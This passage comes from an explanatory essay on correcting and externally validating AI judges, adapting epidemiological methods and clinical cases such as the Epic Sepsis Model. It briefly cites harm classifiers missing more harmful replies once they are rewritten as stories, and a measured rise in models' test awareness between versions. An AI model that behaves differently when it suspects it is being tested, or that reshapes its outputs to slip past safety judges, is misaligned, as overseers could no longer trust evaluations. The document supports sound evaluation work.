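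|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 3.7% | | |
| Related | 9.0% | 30% | 11% |
| Distantly related | 17.2% | 55% | 33% |

In their own tests, the team ran 108 models on clinical trial data. For related patients, most of the loss in performance came from the narrower mix of people in the trials. For distantly related patients, more than half of the loss remained after adjusting for that mix, so those models had a real fault in the new setting. The published results may also differ from the team's own because favourable validations are published more often, although the trial data and the choice of models differed too.

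The loss seems to depend on how well researchers built the model. The median loss was 0.9% for models with a low risk of bias, meaning few weaknesses in their design and analysis, and 12% for those with a high risk. But only 20 of the 556 models the team assessed had a low risk.

Calibration was poor even in patients who more closely resembled the original ones. In the team's own tests, the typical error in a predicted risk was half the average risk, and it was about the same for related and distantly related patients. The team also tested whether decisions based on the predictions would do more good than harm at three treatment thresholds. Only 22 of 132 evaluations showed no net harm at any of the three.

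## Correcting an AI judge's scores for its known errors

When only the share of flawed outputs has changed, a developer who knows the new share can recalculate a checklist's predictive values. The share that the judge flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out flaws the judge missed. If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula from epidemiology can correct the flagged share. The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new outputs, which is often doubtful.

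### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The cases that the test flags are a mixture of real ones and false alarms:

**flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

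The corrected rate is (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where the denominator is Youden's J. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 900 of 10,000 outputs. The formula gives (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or 4.7%, which is about 471 flawed outputs. The judge would flag 424 of those and about 476 of the 9,529 sound ones, which adds up to the 900 observed. The raw figure of 9% is therefore almost twice the true one. If more than a third of the outputs were flawed, this judge's misses would outnumber its false alarms and the raw figure would be too low. At exactly a third, the two kinds of error cancel out.

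Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges. In their notation a positive verdict means a correct answer, so their sensitivity is specificity here and vice versa, but J is the same. They tested the correction with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction moved the judge's estimated win rates closer to the users' for all six chatbots. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of repetitions, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

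The same approach works for rubrics with several grades. Instead of two error rates, it uses a table showing, for each grade people assigned, how often the judge gave each possible grade. In a simulation with 1,000 conference papers and six grades, the judge gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one. The correction, based on 200 labelled papers, brought the figure to about 265.

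The intervals are wide because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge has assessed *n* outputs, and people have labelled separate sets of flawed and sound outputs to measure its error rates, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly

**√[flagged × (1 − flagged) ÷ *n* + true² × sens × (1 − sens) ÷ flawed labels + (1 − true)² × spec × (1 − spec) ÷ sound labels] ÷ J**

With 250 flawed and 250 sound labelled outputs, the 4.7% in the example has a margin of ±3.1 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most outputs are sound. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that would divide the 500 labels into about 61 flawed and 439 sound outputs, which reduces the margin to ±2.4 points.

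The developer could also have people check 500 randomly chosen new outputs without using the judge. That gives a margin of ±1.9 points, which is better than either. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats this method. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are flawed, which is the most favourable case, and about 96% when 5% are flawed. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini did meet the requirement on an easier benchmark. The correction therefore saves labels mainly when a developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them on later outputs.

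### What has to stay the same

Old error rates can be reused if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the output is sound. The judge must be as likely to flag a flawed output in the new population as in the labelled one, and the same must hold for sound outputs. The share of flawed outputs can change. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the new answers were correct, and the correction stayed unbiased as the share of correct answers in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%.

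Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of an output, or the type of prompt, may also affect the judge. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long outputs, correcting each group's scores and combining the results. This helps only with differences that someone has thought of. The spectrum effect also violates the assumption: if a new model's flaws are subtler, the correction underestimates how many there are.

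Small changes in specificity matter a great deal when flaws are rare. Suppose the judge in the example still has a sensitivity of 90%, but its specificity has slipped from 95% to 92% on the new outputs. The 900 flags now consist of 110 real flaws and 790 false alarms, and the true flaw rate is 1.2%. A developer who still used the old specificity would report 4.7%, almost four times the truth. The general formula for the error is

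**error = [true rate × (actual − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (assumed − actual specificity)] ÷ assumed J**

Here the error is 0.988 × 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or 3.5 points. Dividing by J makes the error larger for weak judges. When the true flaw rate rises by one point, the flagged rate rises by only J points, so the correction has to multiply every difference in the flagged rate by 1/J, and it multiplies mistakes by the same factor. With a J of 0.1, the same error in specificity would throw the result off by about 30 points.

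### When a judge treats two models differently

Errors of that size occur with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each answer's reasoning, with the final choice removed, led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key showed whether the judges were right.

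In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The other judge had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's and 0.18 on Gemma's. Most of the difference for Mistral Large was in specificity, since it failed 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Fiedler then imagined a developer who had labels for the answers of Qwen, the older model in this scenario, and used the judge's error rates on those answers to correct both models' scores. The table shows the estimated accuracies with Mistral Large as the judge.

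| Biology questions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

The raw verdicts already put the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction more than doubled the false gap. When both models share one set of error rates, the correction divides the raw gap by J, and −12.7 ÷ 0.38 is about −33. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong answer. With the other judge, the shared correction widened the raw gap from −11.5 to −21.8 points. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

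It is unclear why the judges failed so many of Gemma's correct answers. Both failed the same share, which suggests that the cause may lie in the answers. Gemma may often have picked the right option after reasoning that didn't support it. In that case the judges were assessing the reasoning, as instructed, and the answer key was a poor reference standard for it.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before relying on a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is only weak evidence that the shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

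Errors can also cancel out by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the accuracy gap between the two models at 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. But they put both models at about 70% accuracy, when the models answered only 33% and 31% of questions correctly.

These judges were weak. A developer with a better one would see less amplification, but the mismatch would remain. Even with a J of 0.8, differences in error rates as large as those in biology would have shifted Gemma's estimated accuracy by about 22 points.

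The same arithmetic applies to comparisons that developers publish. For example, Anthropic's judge measured an 8-point rise in test awareness from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. If the judge had the same error rates on both models and a J of 0.7, the true rise would be about 11 points. If it raised more false alarms on the newer model, the true rise could be smaller or zero.

### When only the style changes

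Changing the style of a reply can change a judge's error rates, even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four models that decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had another language model rewrite them as bullet lists, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten replies agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful. Rewriting replies as stories changed the judges' error rates the most.

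| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original → story | Harmless replies flagged: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Three of the judges became more lenient and Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. J changed less than the error rates did, because fewer false alarms partly made up for the extra misses. WildGuard's J fell from 0.86 to 0.82. A developer who monitored only J could therefore overlook a change that ruins the correction.

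Suppose a chatbot writes all its replies as stories and 10% of them are harmful. HarmBench's judge would flag 64% of the harmful replies and 14% of the harmless ones, or 19% overall. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates for the original style gives (0.19 + 0.78 − 1) ÷ 0.66, or −4.5%. The developer would round this up to zero and conclude that the chatbot never produces harmful replies.

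The percentages are rough because each is based on 50 replies. WildGuard's misses, for example, rose from one to six. Bullet lists changed the error rates only a little and slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The four judges all date from 2024, and more recent evidence shows smaller effects. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the tone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts for two judges and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges they tested.

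### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who doubts the old error rates can have people label some of the new outputs. Prediction-powered inference uses these labels to measure the judge's average error directly, without separating misses from false alarms:

**true rate = flagged rate among the unlabelled outputs + (share that people find flawed − share that the judge flags, both in the labelled sample)**

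Suppose the judge flags 9% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs as flawed. In a random sample of 500 others, people find flaws in 4.8% and the judge flags 9.2%. The judge's rate is 4.4 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 outputs is 9 − 4.4, or 4.6%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

**true rate = share that people find flawed in the sample + λ × (flagged rate among the unlabelled outputs − flagged rate in the sample)**

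The adjustment corrects for chance differences between the sample and the other outputs. In the example, the judge flagged slightly more of the sample than of the other outputs, so the sample probably contains slightly too many flaws. λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get. At 1 the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at 0 the judge's scores have no effect. The best value here is about 0.44, which gives 4.7%.

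*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the precision of these methods mathematically. Its formulas give the following margins for the example, with 500 randomly chosen labels in each case.

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 |

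Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no method can do better than PPI++ with the best λ. In the example, ordinary prediction-powered inference is slightly worse than not using the judge, because most of the judge's alarms are false. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight.

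These results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the population the developer wants to measure. If the labelled outputs come from an older model or an easier set of prompts, prediction-powered inference can be biased even when the judge's error rates haven't changed. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, it was biased whenever the share of correct answers differed between the labelled set and the new one.

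The Rogan-Gladen correction can use old labels but assumes stable error rates. Prediction-powered inference allows any error rates but needs new labels for every new population, about 500 for a margin of ±1.5 points in the example. Fiedler shows that if a developer applies PPI++ to a new model with labels from an old one, the only λ that gives an unbiased answer is 1/J. That value turns the formula into the Rogan-Gladen correction, so the developer must still assume stable error rates.

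PPI++ also did better than the shared correction on the biology questions, with the same total of about 240 labels divided between the two models. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly missed the true value. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled sample, in which Gemma's lead was apparently larger than in the rest of the data.

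### Labels from the wrong raters or the wrong outputs

Sometimes a developer has plenty of labels, but they come from the wrong population. Crowdworkers may be younger than the people who will use a health chatbot, or may skip the most disturbing conversations. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from causal inference to this problem.

The method combines two models. The first predicts a person's rating from their characteristics, the content and a "persona" rating, which a language model gives by judging the output as if it were that kind of person. The second calculates weights that make the labelled sample resemble the new population. The estimate is the average prediction for the new population plus the weighted average error of the predictions on the labelled sample.

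An invented example shows why this is called doubly robust. Suppose 4% of short answers and 12% of long ones are flawed. The labelled sample contains 80% short answers, so the plain average of its labels is 5.6%. But the new population is half short and half long, so its true flaw rate is 8%.

- A bad prediction model expects 5% flaws in every answer. It is 1 point too high for short answers and 7 points too low for long ones. With the right weights (0.625 for short answers and 2.5 for long ones), the average error is 3 points, and 5 + 3 gives the correct 8%.
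- A good prediction model expects 4% and 12%, which averages 8% in the new population. Its errors on the labelled sample are zero on average within each group, so bad weights do no harm.
- With the bad predictions and no weights, the estimate is 5 + 0.6, or 5.6%, and the method has achieved nothing.

The method needs no labels from the new population, only examples of its outputs and a description of its raters. But it assumes that the same kind of person would rate the same content in the same way in both populations. This assumption would fail if, for example, long answers in the new population had more flaws that the measured features don't capture. The labelled data must also include cases resembling each important part of the new population, because the method works by giving those cases more weight.

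Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which they deliberately created mismatches. The first had 1,000 real conversations, with GPT-5 supplying the "human" ratings, and the second had 300 conversations with 25 real human ratings each. The method's 95% intervals contained the true average in 93% of trials on the first dataset and 86% on the second, which is well short of 95% even with thousands of ratings to learn from. The intervals from PPI++ almost never contained the true average.

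### Auditing the correction for each new system

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing whether an old correction still works before using it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take outputs from one system that have both a judge's score and a more reliable label. Fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into the labels they predict. The curve may also take the length of the output into account.
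2. For each new system, obtain reliable labels for a small random sample of its outputs. Subtract the predicted label from the actual one to get a residual for each output.
3. Test whether the average residual is zero. If it is clearly not, fit a new curve for that system or don't report an absolute score for it.

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method works with scores on a scale, so it suits rubrics like HealthBench's that have no pass mark. Landesberg and Narayan tried it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the curve on Llama 3.3 70B and audited four other systems: the same model run again, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to give confusing, low-quality answers. The first three passed. The unhelpful system failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores predicted from the curve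 were much too high for its answers.

That failure was easy to detect. The reliable labels also came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge (GPT-4.1 nano) can be matched to an expensive one. A separate test on programming tasks used automatic checks of the code as the reference. The audit found a subtler error in that test, where GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points.

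Landesberg and Narayan also compared their scoring method with the Rogan-Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. Their method's confidence intervals were nine times narrower, partly because it uses the judge's full score and not just a yes or no. However, when they fitted the curve on a sample with a win rate of 30%, their method's estimate was 14 points below the true win rate of 51%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which was designed to handle this kind of shift, stayed within a point of the true rate. Catching the error in their method would require an audit.

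The audit requires 50 to 200 fresh labels per system, beyond those used to fit the curve. In the main experiment, labels for 5% of the prompts, about 250, were enough to rank 99% of pairs of systems correctly. But a small audit can miss small changes. In the example where specificity falls from 95% to 92%, the average residual is −3.5 points. An audit with 50 labels would miss this more often than not, but one with 200 would usually detect it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, for instance if the judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest checking the residuals separately for low, middle and high scores when more labels are available.

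A developer who has audited the new system doesn't have to rely on the old correction, even if it passes the audit. The audit labels come from a random sample of the new system's outputs, which is what PPI++ needs. In the running example, PPI++ with 200 audit labels would estimate the flaw rate to within about 2.3 points, without assuming anything about the judge's old error rates.

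## How to carry out an external validation

An external validation measures how accurate the unchanged evaluator is in a stated population and whether acting on its verdicts does more good than harm there. It covers more than a transport audit, which tests whether an old correction still works for one new system. Riley and colleagues divide the work into five steps: obtaining suitable data, applying the model, measuring its performance, measuring its usefulness and reporting the results. They wrote for medical researchers, but the steps also suit a language-model judge. Suppose a developer has a judge that reads transcripts of AI agents at work and flags the flawed ones for a human reviewer. About 1% of transcripts are flawed, and in earlier tests the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

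### Fixing the target and freezing the evaluator

Researchers often validate a model on whatever data they already have, which may not represent the people the model is meant for. UK Biobank, a large British health database, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so validating a model for all adults there leaves doubt about how well it works outside that age range. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) examined 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation. Only 56% stated specifically what kind of transfer they were testing, such as a move to new hospitals or a later period. Another 26% were vague, and the rest only discussed external validation as future work.

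Alpers and Westphal want researchers to describe the population, the context and the technical requirements twice, once for the validation data and once for the intended use. The difference between the two descriptions is the validation gap. The developer of the transcript judge might describe the intended use as "English-language coding sessions run by our next model, with complete tool outputs, where a reviewer reads every flagged transcript." If only the current model's transcripts are available for validation, the gap is the change of model.

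Riley and colleagues recommend checking that whoever determined the outcome did not know the predictors, and that every predictor will be available when the model is used. Reviewers should therefore label transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge's input should not include a user complaint that arrives a week later.

Freezing a clinical rule means keeping its items, weights and threshold unchanged. The judge has more parts to freeze, including the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the way the software shortens long transcripts. *When Rubrics Backfire* shows that rubric edits can preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark and still lower its accuracy in another domain. The developer also needs a rule for handling transcripts on which the judge returns no usable verdict. If these tend to be the long, complicated ones, dropping them makes the judge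 look better than it is.

### Measuring how related the new cases are

A good result means more if the new cases differ from the old ones. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) measured this difference with a "membership model", a regression that predicts from a patient's findings and outcome whether the patient belongs to the old data or the new. A high c-statistic means that the groups differ and the validation tests transportability. If the c-statistic is near 0.5, the model can't distinguish the groups, so the validation tests little more than reproducibility.

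For the judge, the membership model could use transcript length, the number of tool calls, the type of task and the reviewer's label. If the model separates old transcripts from new ones with a c-statistic of 0.95 and the judge still performs well on the new ones, the developer has good evidence that the judge transports. But the membership model can only detect differences in the features it uses. Two sets of transcripts may match on length and task while one contains much subtler flaws.

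### The calibration slope

The observed-to-expected ratio shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low on average. The calibration slope shows whether they are too extreme. To calculate it, researchers convert each predicted risk into odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk), take the logarithm, and fit a logistic regression to the new outcomes:

**log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds**

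The slope *b* should ideally be 1. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *a* is zero. A predicted risk of 90% has odds of 9. Halving the log-odds gives odds of √9, or 3, so the actual risk is 75%. Likewise, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 25%. Overfitting often produces slopes below 1 because it makes the weights too large.

Neither the ratio nor the slope is enough by itself. The heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues tested had a nearly perfect ratio but a slope of only 0.72. Their breast-cancer model had a slope of 1.10, statistically compatible with 1, but predicted too few recurrences. They also recommend plotting a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. The common alternative, which compares averages in ten equal groups of patients, would have hidden most of the heart-attack model's errors, because nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20% and the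 errors were above that.

A judge that only answers yes or no has no calibration slope. If a judge instead gives ratings from 1 to 10, the developer can use old transcripts to estimate how often transcripts with each rating have a flaw, keep those estimates unchanged, and calculate the slope on new transcripts.

### How many cases a validation needs

For many years the usual advice was to include at least 100 cases, and preferably 200, in the rarer class. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) arrived at these numbers in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by drawing samples of different sizes from a large dataset and testing six published models on them. The rarer class matters most because its size limits how much researchers can learn about bad cases. With 100 flawed transcripts, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about ±6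 points, no matter how many sound transcripts the developer adds. With 200 flawed transcripts, the margin is about ±4 points.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, object that the rule of thumb ignores the spread of predicted risks, which also affects precision. They replace it with a calculation for each model. The researcher states the expected share of bad cases, model performance and distribution of predictions, then decides how narrow each confidence interval should be. The calculation gives a required sample size for each performance measure, and the study needs the largest of them.

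Their example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% do. Reaching the chosen precision requires 347 patients for the c-statistic, 423 for the observed-to-expected ratio, and 949 for the calibration slope. They then simulated validations of various sizes for a model whose predictions were exactly right, to see how much the calibration curves varied by chance.

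| Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Spread of the curves over most of their range |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

Under the old minimum, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have looked 10 points off. Increasing the sample from 949 patients to 2,137 helps only slightly, and Riley and colleagues doubt that the gain would justify the expense.

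Validating the transcript judge takes a lot of labeling, even at the old minimum. If 1% of transcripts are flawed, a developer has to label about 10,000 random ones to find 100 flawed ones, which takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

Enriched sampling reduces the labelling work. The developer uses a quick filter to pick out suspicious transcripts, labels a larger share of those than of the rest, and weights each labelled transcript by the number of transcripts it represents. For example, the filter might mark 10,000 of 100,000 transcripts as suspicious, and those 10,000 might contain 80% of the flaws.

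| | Suspicious | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Flawed | 800 | 200 |
| Labelled at random | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Flawed transcripts found | 160 | about 7 |
| Weight of each | 5 | 30 |

The judge's sensitivity is then the total weight of the flawed transcripts it flags, divided by the total weight of all the flawed ones. Because the weights are unequal, the 167 flawed transcripts give only about as much precision as 100 randomly drawn ones, calculated as (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), provided the judge is about equally sensitive in both groups. The developer gets this precision by labelling 5,000 transcripts instead of 10,000. Without the weights, the result would mainly measure sensitivity to flaws that the filter can find, and flaws would look far more common than they are, as in any defect-heavy test set.

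Using the judge's own flags to choose which transcripts to label gives an imprecise estimate of its sensitivity. In 10,000 transcripts, the judge flags 585, of which 90 are flawed, and misses 10 flawed transcripts among the other 9,415, so its true sensitivity is 90%. A developer who labels all the flagged transcripts and a random 1,000 of the others will find one missed flaw on average, but the estimated sensitivity would be 100% if they found none and 83% if they found two. A filter that works differently from the judge, such as user complaints or failed software tests, is more likely to bring the judge's misses into the heavily sampled group.

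### Why one site is not enough

During the pandemic, hospitals could choose among many models for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die. de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested several of them on patient records from many countries. Van Calster and colleagues summarise the results for one, the Wang clinical model, in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The cohorts ranged from 25 to 25,056 patients, with a median of 283.

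| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A prediction interval gives the range in which the result at a new site will probably fall. At one new hospital, the model might predict 100 deaths where 23 occur, and at another it might predict 100 where 189 occur. A confidence interval only describes the uncertainty of the average. In its simplest form, the prediction interval is

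**average ± k × √(variance between sites + squared standard error of the average)**

where *k* is about 2 and somewhat larger when there are few sites. Suppose a judge's sensitivity averages 80% at ten sites, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them and negligible sampling error at each. The confidence interval for the average runs from about 76% to 84%, but the prediction interval for an eleventh site runs from about 68% to 92%. With 100 sites, the confidence interval would shrink to ±1 point, while the prediction interval would still be about ±10.

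In the Wang results, the interval for the slope lies entirely below 1, so the predictions are too extreme almost everywhere, and the developers could shrink them once for all hospitals. A single correction to the average ratio would help much less. If every hospital multiplied the predicted risks by 0.65, the ratio would be right on average, but its interval would still run from about 0.35 to 2.9, and hospitals could correct the remaining error only with local data.

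Researchers with data from several sites can estimate this variation while they build a model, by a method called internal-external validation:

1. Set one site aside and build the model on all the others.
2. Test the model on the site left out.
3. Repeat until every site has been the test site once.
4. Pool the results and measure how much they vary. Then build the final model on all the sites.

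de Winkel and colleagues did this with 11,931 patients from 14 studies of bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm, using a model that predicts how well patients recover. Bootstrapping, which tests only reproducibility, put the c-statistic at 0.77. The average at the left-out studies was 0.74, not much lower, but the results ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. A team that had validated the model only in the best-performing study would have reported 0.84, with a reassuringly narrow confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.86.

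In the study where the c-statistic was 0.52, the calibration slope was 0.10, so the predictions were almost worthless. Case mix does not seem to explain this failure, although de Winkel and colleagues say it does. By their own figures, a model with correct predictions would have had a c-statistic of 0.78 on the same patients. Something about the predictors or the outcome must have worked differently in that study.

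Each round of internal-external validation tests a slightly different model, so the results describe the method of building the model more directly than the final model. Alpers and Westphal ask researchers to say which of the two they are estimating. The distinction matters when a developer has learned a judge's rubric or threshold from labelled data. The developer can choose both using transcripts from four of five model families, test the judge on the fifth, and repeat until each family has been held out once. If nothing about the judge comes from labelled data, testing the same judge separately on each family is enough.

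A hospital counts as a site because its patients tend to be similar and share the same staff and equipment. For an AI judge, a site is a group of transcripts that are alike because they share something such as a model family, task domain, language or period. Ten thousand transcripts from one model are therefore a large sample from one site, like ten thousand patients from one hospital.

Developers can't test every combination of model family, domain and language. Four families, three domains and two languages make 24 sites, and if 1% of transcripts are flawed, finding 100 flawed ones at each site would take 240,000 random transcripts. Model family is a sensible place to start, because a judge can have very different error rates on two models that answer the same questions. Time period deserves a separate test, because the judge will always work on transcripts newer than those used to build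 it. For this test, the developer does all the setup on older transcripts and tests the judge on the newest.

### Whether any model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can definitively call a prediction model validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a single external validation shows only how the model performed in one setting at one time. They also criticise journals that require an external validation in every paper presenting a new model, because researchers may respond by reporting one favourable setting.

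They are equally critical of simple pass-fail tests. Some researchers call a model validated if the new confidence interval includes the original c-statistic, which makes it easier for a model to pass in a small study. Two of de Winkel's 14 studies are an example. In one with 117 patients, the c-statistic was 0.66, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.79, which includes the original 0.77. In another with 2,143 patients, it was 0.68, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.71. The model would pass in the first study and fail in the second, even though it did slightly better in the second.

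Taken literally, the argument would rule out calling any thermometer validated, because no number of tests can guarantee that it will work in the next room. Yet people reasonably call some thermometers validated. Van Calster and colleagues concede that good, consistent results from tens of varied settings would be important and reassuring. The amount of variation in performance is what matters in practice, and researchers can measure it. The Ottawa ankle rules had consistently high sensitivity but very variable specificity, so it is defensible to call them validated for catching fractures, but not for the number of X-rays they avoid.

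Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation before each new use, and monitoring afterwards. The case for this is stronger for AI judges than for clinical rules for ankle injuries. A prediction interval is reliable only if the next site resembles the sites already tested about as much as they resemble one another. This is often true of a new hospital, but a new generation of models may differ from all its predecessors in the same direction, for example by making subtler mistakes. Even a narrow interval from older models would then be misleading.

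### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to more than half of American hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic built the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although there was little independent evidence that it was accurate.

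In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 28,000 adults with more than 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported c-statistics of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the counts. Set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of alerts were for patients with sepsis, so doctors would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If they re-evaluated a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations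 per case. The sensitivity of 33% and specificity of about 83% give a Youden's J of 0.16.

Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

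The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low c-statistic, which doesn't depend on one. The 183 patients whom the model flagged and doctors treated late are a less impressive figure when compared with everyone whom doctors treated late. Of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time and about 680 didn't. Doctors were therefore late with about 870 patients in total, and the model flagged 21% of them, hardly more than the 18% of all patients that it flagged.

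Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied this weakness in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | c-statistic | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
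| Scores before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis before the patient met the criteria. The model used treatments such as antibiotics as predictors, so part of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own decisions. The c-statistic may have fallen to 0.47 partly because less information is available early in a stay, but a model with that score could not help doctors recognise sepsis sooner. A judge that reads agent transcripts could likewise seem more accurate than it is if the transcripts include the agent's later apology or a user's complaint.

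Results also differed between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports c-statistics from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

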